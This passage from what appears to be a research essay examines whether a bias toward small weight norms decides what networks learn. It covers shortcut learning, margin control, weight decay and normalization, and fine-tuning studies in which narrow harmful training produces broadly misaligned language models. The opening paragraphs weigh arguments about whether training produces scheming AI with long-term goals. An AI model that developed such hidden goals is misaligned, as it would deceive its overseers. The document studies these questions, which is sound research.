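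Belrose and Pope's objection to separable goals affects the norm comparison more directly. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a network with a general-purpose planner and a replaceable goal, because such a planner has to keep information that is useful only for goals the network doesn't have, while a network that specializes in one task can discard it. If they are right, the world model and the optimization procedure no longer cancel out of Hubinger's sum. A set of habits suited to the intended task might then need less norm than a general planner with the simplest possible goal, and the difference could be much larger than the norm any pointer requires. Carlsmith agrees that scheming is much less plausible in networks that have goals only in a loose sense, but expects the worry to remain for AI systems that plan towards explicit goals as people do.

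The simplicity argument also predicts strange goals for schemers. If training always produced the simplest long-term goal, and that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a network trained only to collect gold coins would end up with the hydrogen goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path training takes. Concepts that matter in training may also be easier to turn into goals.

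Lampinen and colleagues' finding about frequent features suggests how that could happen. If gold coins appear constantly in training and hydrogen almost never does, the network probably represents coins more strongly and can read them with smaller weights. With s² at 0.5 for coins and 0.01 for hydrogen, the read-out norms would be 2 and 100. This favours goals related to the training task, including both the intended goal of collecting coins in the current level and the goal of accumulating coins for ever. Those two goals use the same concept of a coin, so their difference in norm depends on how the network represents the time limit.

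## Whether training picks the function with the smaller norm

A designer who knew which of two functions needs the smaller weight norm could use that to predict what a network learns only if training came close to the minimum-norm solution. Theorems such as Musat's describe global optima, whereas real training stops after a finite number of steps and uses a penalty of a specific strength.

### A proxy that training is slow to drop

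Training can use a proxy that the minimum-norm solution ignores, even on a dataset with only four distinct points. In the simplest case from Nagarajan and colleagues, the intended feature always matches the label, and a proxy of +1 or −1 matches it in a fraction p of the examples. Gradient descent on a standard classification loss approaches the direction of the minimum-norm weights if it runs forever. But in runs on 2,048 examples, the proxy's share of the weights seemed to level off, at a higher value when p was higher.

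In the first few steps of training, all examples have about the same loss, so their gradients are about equally large. The majority of examples push the proxy weight up and the minority push it down, so the net change is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share of the examples. Later, the loss on every example becomes tiny, and so do the gradients that could undo this early change.

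For the loss e^(−margin), with very small steps from zero weights, the result can be worked out exactly. Let c be the weight on the intended feature, u the weight on the proxy and t the training time, meaning the step size times the number of steps. Then

c + u = ln(1 + 2pt) and c − u = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The table shows the case p = 0.9.

| Training time t | Intended weight c | Proxy weight u | u/c |
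|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| about 10⁴⁸ | 110 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The proxy weight approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never comes back down. Its relative importance fades only because the intended weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t. At a step size of 0.001, reaching the second row takes a million steps. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that reliance on the proxy fades at the same rate, 1/ln t, in a wider class of linear tasks where the minimum-norm solution ignores the proxy.

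The classifier still relies partly on the proxy, but it gets every input like those in training right because c is larger than u. At t = 1,000, its answer flips only if the proxy contradicts the label and is more than 5.8 times as large as in training.

Neural networks also rely more on the proxy when majority examples are repeated, although the repetition leaves the minimum-norm solution unchanged. Nagarajan and colleagues showed this with a fully connected network on handwritten digits, where the proxy was an extra channel of pixels that were all on or all off, and with a ResNet on small photographs, where it was a coloured line. They measured reliance on the proxy by changing its strength and its relation to the label. They call the imbalance in numbers a statistical skew and distinguish it from a geometric skew, which changes the minimum-norm solution. A norm ranking is the same with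 and without the repetition, so it cannot explain the increased reliance on the proxy.

### Whether large margins are to blame

Puli and colleagues argue that the preference for small norms is a main cause of shortcut learning. For a linear classifier, finding the smallest-norm weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a fixed norm, so they describe this preference as a bias towards large margins.

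Their main example has 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input is the intended feature, which always equals the label. Another is a shortcut with values of +10 and −10 that matches the label in 90% of examples, and the rest are noise. A classifier that uses only the intended feature can fit every training example with a squared weight norm of 1. After 50,000 passes through the data, the trained classifier got every training example right, with a loss of about one billionth, but it got less than 40% right on new data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Unlike the four-point dataset, this one has noise inputs that the classifier can use to memorize the training examples where the shortcut is wrong.

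Their proof compares norms directly. Let k be the number of examples that contradict the shortcut, d the number of inputs and B the size of the shortcut's values. Leaving out correction terms, the lowest norm among classifiers that rely mainly on the shortcut is at most

1/B² + 4k/d.

If fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, every classifier that relies at least as much on the intended feature has a norm of at least

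1/(4 + d/(10k)).

With k = 10, d = 8,000 and B = 100, these bounds are 0.0051 with the shortcut and 0.0119 without it, so relying on the shortcut takes less than half the norm. However, the proof requires at least 80 times as many inputs as contradicting examples, and the experiment had about three times as many, so the theorem describes a more extreme case than the one tested.

Puli and colleagues then changed the loss to discourage large margins. A classifier that uses only the intended feature gives every example the same margin, while one that also uses the shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the minority. They proved that in this linear task, with more examples than inputs, any classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the intended feature. They tested four losses that push margins towards a common value, which they call margin control. One adds a multiple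 of the squared score to the usual loss, and another starts to rise once an example's margin passes a threshold.

All four new losses improved worst-group accuracy on real data. It rose from 72.8% with ordinary training to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. The gains remained when the researchers chose the training settings without group labels. Each figure averages only two runs, and the accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than nine points, but the improvement appeared in every comparison.

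Lim and colleagues reply that shortcuts can persist even under strong margin control. They analyse training with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Their data form clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut matches the label. For a linear network trained on squared error, with cluster centres at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of a cluster has size

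πm/(σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² the spread within clusters.

Suppose m = 1, one cluster has 47.5% of the data, and another has 2.5%. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so the larger cluster's direction has about 13 times the weight. On a new example from the smaller cluster, random variation along the larger cluster's direction then usually affects the output more than the signal along the smaller cluster's direction. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.962, so the difference in cluster size hardly affects them.

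Strong margin control leads to the same solution as squared error. When the penalty on the squared score f² is large, the scores are small, and the usual classification loss is then close to a constant minus yf/2. Adding (λ/2)f² gives, apart from a constant,

(λ/2) · (f − y/(2λ))².

With a strong penalty on the classifier's scores, the training loss is a squared error with smaller target values. The scores shrink, but the classifier gives the same answers as one trained with ordinary squared error and relies on the same shortcuts. When Lim and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with this penalty on four clusters in the plane, its decision boundary matched the one produced by training with squared error.

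The two results are compatible. In the example from Puli and colleagues, the intended feature has no noise, so a linear classifier can fit the labels with zero squared error by ignoring the shortcut. In the clustered data, the spread rules out a perfect fit, and the best compromise favours the common clusters. Margin control therefore removes the preference for the shortcut that comes from weight norm, but not the preference that comes from the loss. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear networks on simple clusters. For real photographs, the gains from margin control suggest that large margins cause part of the problem, but worst-group accuracy is still only about 80%, so there may be other causes.

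### What a stronger penalty does

The norm ranking determines which function training picks only when the losses are equal or the penalty is very weak. In the four-point dataset with p = 0.9 and the same loss function, minimizing the sum of loss and penalty gives the proxy 0.14 times the weight of the intended feature at a penalty strength of 0.0001, 0.27 times at 0.01, and 0.65 times at 1. A stronger penalty increases reliance on the proxy here because it stops the intended feature's weight from growing.

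Puli and colleagues found a similar result in a version of their linear task with 800 inputs. A penalty of 10⁻⁸ raised accuracy on the shifted data to about 50%, but larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the intended feature's, so a classifier with a limited norm could reduce the loss more by using the shortcut.

A stronger penalty can help the intended function by discouraging the memorization of exceptions, but only if the exceptions contribute enough to the loss. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, the intended feature is noisy and the proxy contradicts the label ten times. The loss on an example is the amount by which its margin falls short of 1, and each classifier memorizes examples only where this lowers its total of loss and penalty. The table gives the lowest total for classifiers that use just one of the two features.

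| Penalty strength | How examples count in the loss | Proxy | Intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | All equally | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | Half for the ten exceptions | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | All equally | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Half for the ten exceptions | 0.87 | 0.39 |

When the penalty is weak, memorizing its ten exceptions adds about 0.02 to the proxy classifier's total of loss plus penalty, however much the exceptions count. When the penalty is strong, memorizing them adds too much. If all examples count equally, the classifier can get the exceptions wrong with little increase in loss, since they make up only 1% of the data. If the exceptions count for half the loss, getting them wrong also adds too much, and the intended feature has the lower total.

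Experiments with image classifiers gave the same pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained 50-layer ResNets either on the average loss or on the loss of whichever group was doing worst. They raised the penalty coefficient from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, which stopped the networks from fitting every training photograph. The table gives accuracy on new photographs from the worst-performing group.

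| Training objective | Dataset | Usual penalty | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Average loss | CelebA | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Worst group's loss | Waterbirds | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Worst group's loss | CelebA | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

The strong penalty helped only when training minimized the loss on the worst group. When training minimized the average loss, the networks did poorly on the rare groups even in the training data, where accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA.

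Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the examples, worked at least as well as the strong penalty. The benefit may therefore have come from preventing the networks from memorizing every example, rather than from their low norm. For BERT, a language model, early stopping improved results on the MultiNLI task, but a stronger penalty did not.

In the later work on model size, Sagawa and colleagues varied the penalty strength from 10⁻⁹ to 100 in a linear classifier with 10,000 random features. When they upweighted the rare groups, a strong penalty gave the lowest worst-group error but a higher average error. Without upweighting, the classifier did badly on the worst group at every strength. When they instead balanced the groups by deleting examples, it did reasonably well at most strengths.

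The penalty also interacts with step size. In ordinary training on CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points between combinations of step size and weight decay. In the two runs they compared closely, the one with larger values of both did better. They suggest that large values make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing, which would imitate margin control. If so, weight decay helps by keeping training away from the minimum-norm solution.

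### Weights that can shrink without changing the function

The ResNets in these experiments used batch normalization layers, which subtract the average from their inputs and divide by the spread. If every weight feeding such a layer becomes ten times smaller, the inputs and their spread do too, so the layer's output stays the same. The squared norm of those weights can therefore shrink from 100 to 1, or to 0.01, without changing the function the network computes. This holds until the spread is so small that the constant added to it, to avoid dividing by zero, affects the output.

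Weights followed by normalization add almost nothing to R(f), however complicated the patterns they detect. The norm measured in a trained network therefore reflects the step size and the length of training more than the function. The final layer is different because no normalization follows it, so shrinking its weights shrinks the scores.

Weight decay still affects the normalized weights by changing the speed of learning. If halving the weights leaves the function unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight doubles. A step of gradient descent then changes the halved weights by twice as much, which is four times as much relative to their size. This may well influence which function training finds, but not by penalizing one function more than another.

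Most large language models can also be rescaled with almost no change to the function they compute. Each block takes a normalized copy of a running signal as input and adds its result to that signal. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, shrinking the input embeddings and everything the blocks add by the same factor would hardly change the normalized copies. Attention layers can be rescaled too, because their scores depend on the product of two weight matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the norm but keeps the product the same.

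### Fine-tuned language models

For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. If Apte is right that weight decay in large-scale training mainly helps stability and the final loss, a norm ranking may be of little use for predicting what a model learns in its initial training. Norms are easier to compare in fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, so weight decay on them penalizes the size of the change, and the relevant quantity is the norm a new behaviour adds to the existing network.

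Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, on risky financial advice. They wanted to know whether a different route through training would lead to a model that gives bad financial advice but otherwise behaves well. They tried 29 schedules for the step size, some lowering it smoothly and others raising and lowering it in cycles. Other language models rated each run's alignment on unrelated questions from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

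With only 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 or 17 points. With 200 or 320 questions it fell to between 1.5 and about 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores. On the 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84.

This suggests that the broadly harmful solution doesn't depend on one particular schedule. It doesn't show why training reaches that solution, because Zhang and colleagues measured loss and not norm. All 29 runs may have ended in the same solution, as they note, or in different solutions that are equally harmful. They also tried these schedules on only one model and one kind of advice. A narrow solution exists, since other researchers reached it by adding a penalty, but training with these schedules didn't reach it. A lower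 norm for the broad solution would explain this, but so would a lower loss or faster learning.

### How to measure it

A direct test would need separate estimates of each function's norm and a record of which function training picks. The images that Shah and colleagues built, with a handwritten digit above a photograph, would suit this test because the digit and the photograph each predict the label perfectly. Researchers could pair the digits with the photographs at random and make two more training sets from the resulting images, one labeled by digit and the other by photograph. A network that fits the first set has to compute the digit function, and one that fits the second has to compute the photograph function. Both sets contain the same images, so the two norms refer to the same inputs.

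The researchers would use one architecture for both, preferably without normalization layers, and train with weight decay until the norm stops falling. If they need normalization, they could rescale each group of weights that feeds a normalization layer to a fixed norm and compare only the remaining weights. They would also have to rebalance neighbouring layers so that an uneven split of scale between them does not inflate the norm.

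The margins have to match as well. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or skip connections, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the output by c^L. Rescaling a network with squared norm N and smallest margin m to a smallest margin of 1 therefore changes its squared norm to N/m^(2/L). Suppose a three-layer network for the photographs has a squared norm of 300 and a smallest margin of 8, while one for the digits has a squared norm of 200 and a smallest margin of 1. After rescaling, the squared norms are 75 and 200, so the photograph network now has the smaller norm. The average losses should match too, because two networks with the same smallest margin can still have different margins on the other examples.

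Estimating each function's minimum norm takes many runs from different random starting weights, and the lowest norm found is the best estimate. The ranking of the two functions would be fairly convincing if their lowest norms were 75 and 200 and repeated runs for each function differed by only 5 or 10, but not if the two sets of results overlapped.

The researchers would then train on the original images, where both parts predict the label, and check which part each network uses. Suppose most networks use the digit and end with a norm near 200, but a network that uses the photograph can fit the same images at the same margin with a norm of 75. Training would then have picked the function with the much larger norm. If the networks instead end with a norm below 75, they may have learned a blend of the two functions, or a version of one that works only on these images.

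Repeating the runs without weight decay and with several strengths of it would show how much it contributes. The researchers could also make the digits fainter, which raises the norm needed to use them, and check whether the networks switch to the photographs at the brightness where the two functions have equal norm. Faint digits are slower to learn, so a switch would not prove that norm is responsible. To separate the effect of norm from that of learning speed, the researchers could take a network that already uses the photograph and continue training it on the original images with weight decay. If norm decides the outcome and the photograph function has the lower norm, the network should keep using the photograph, however quickly a new network would learn the digits.

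The same design could work for narrow and broad harmfulness in language models, using the norm of the LoRA matrices instead of the whole network's norm. The training texts would also need to match in superficial ways. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that once the researchers evened out response lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A difference in norm between two fine-tuned models could likewise come from the length of the answers they learned to give.
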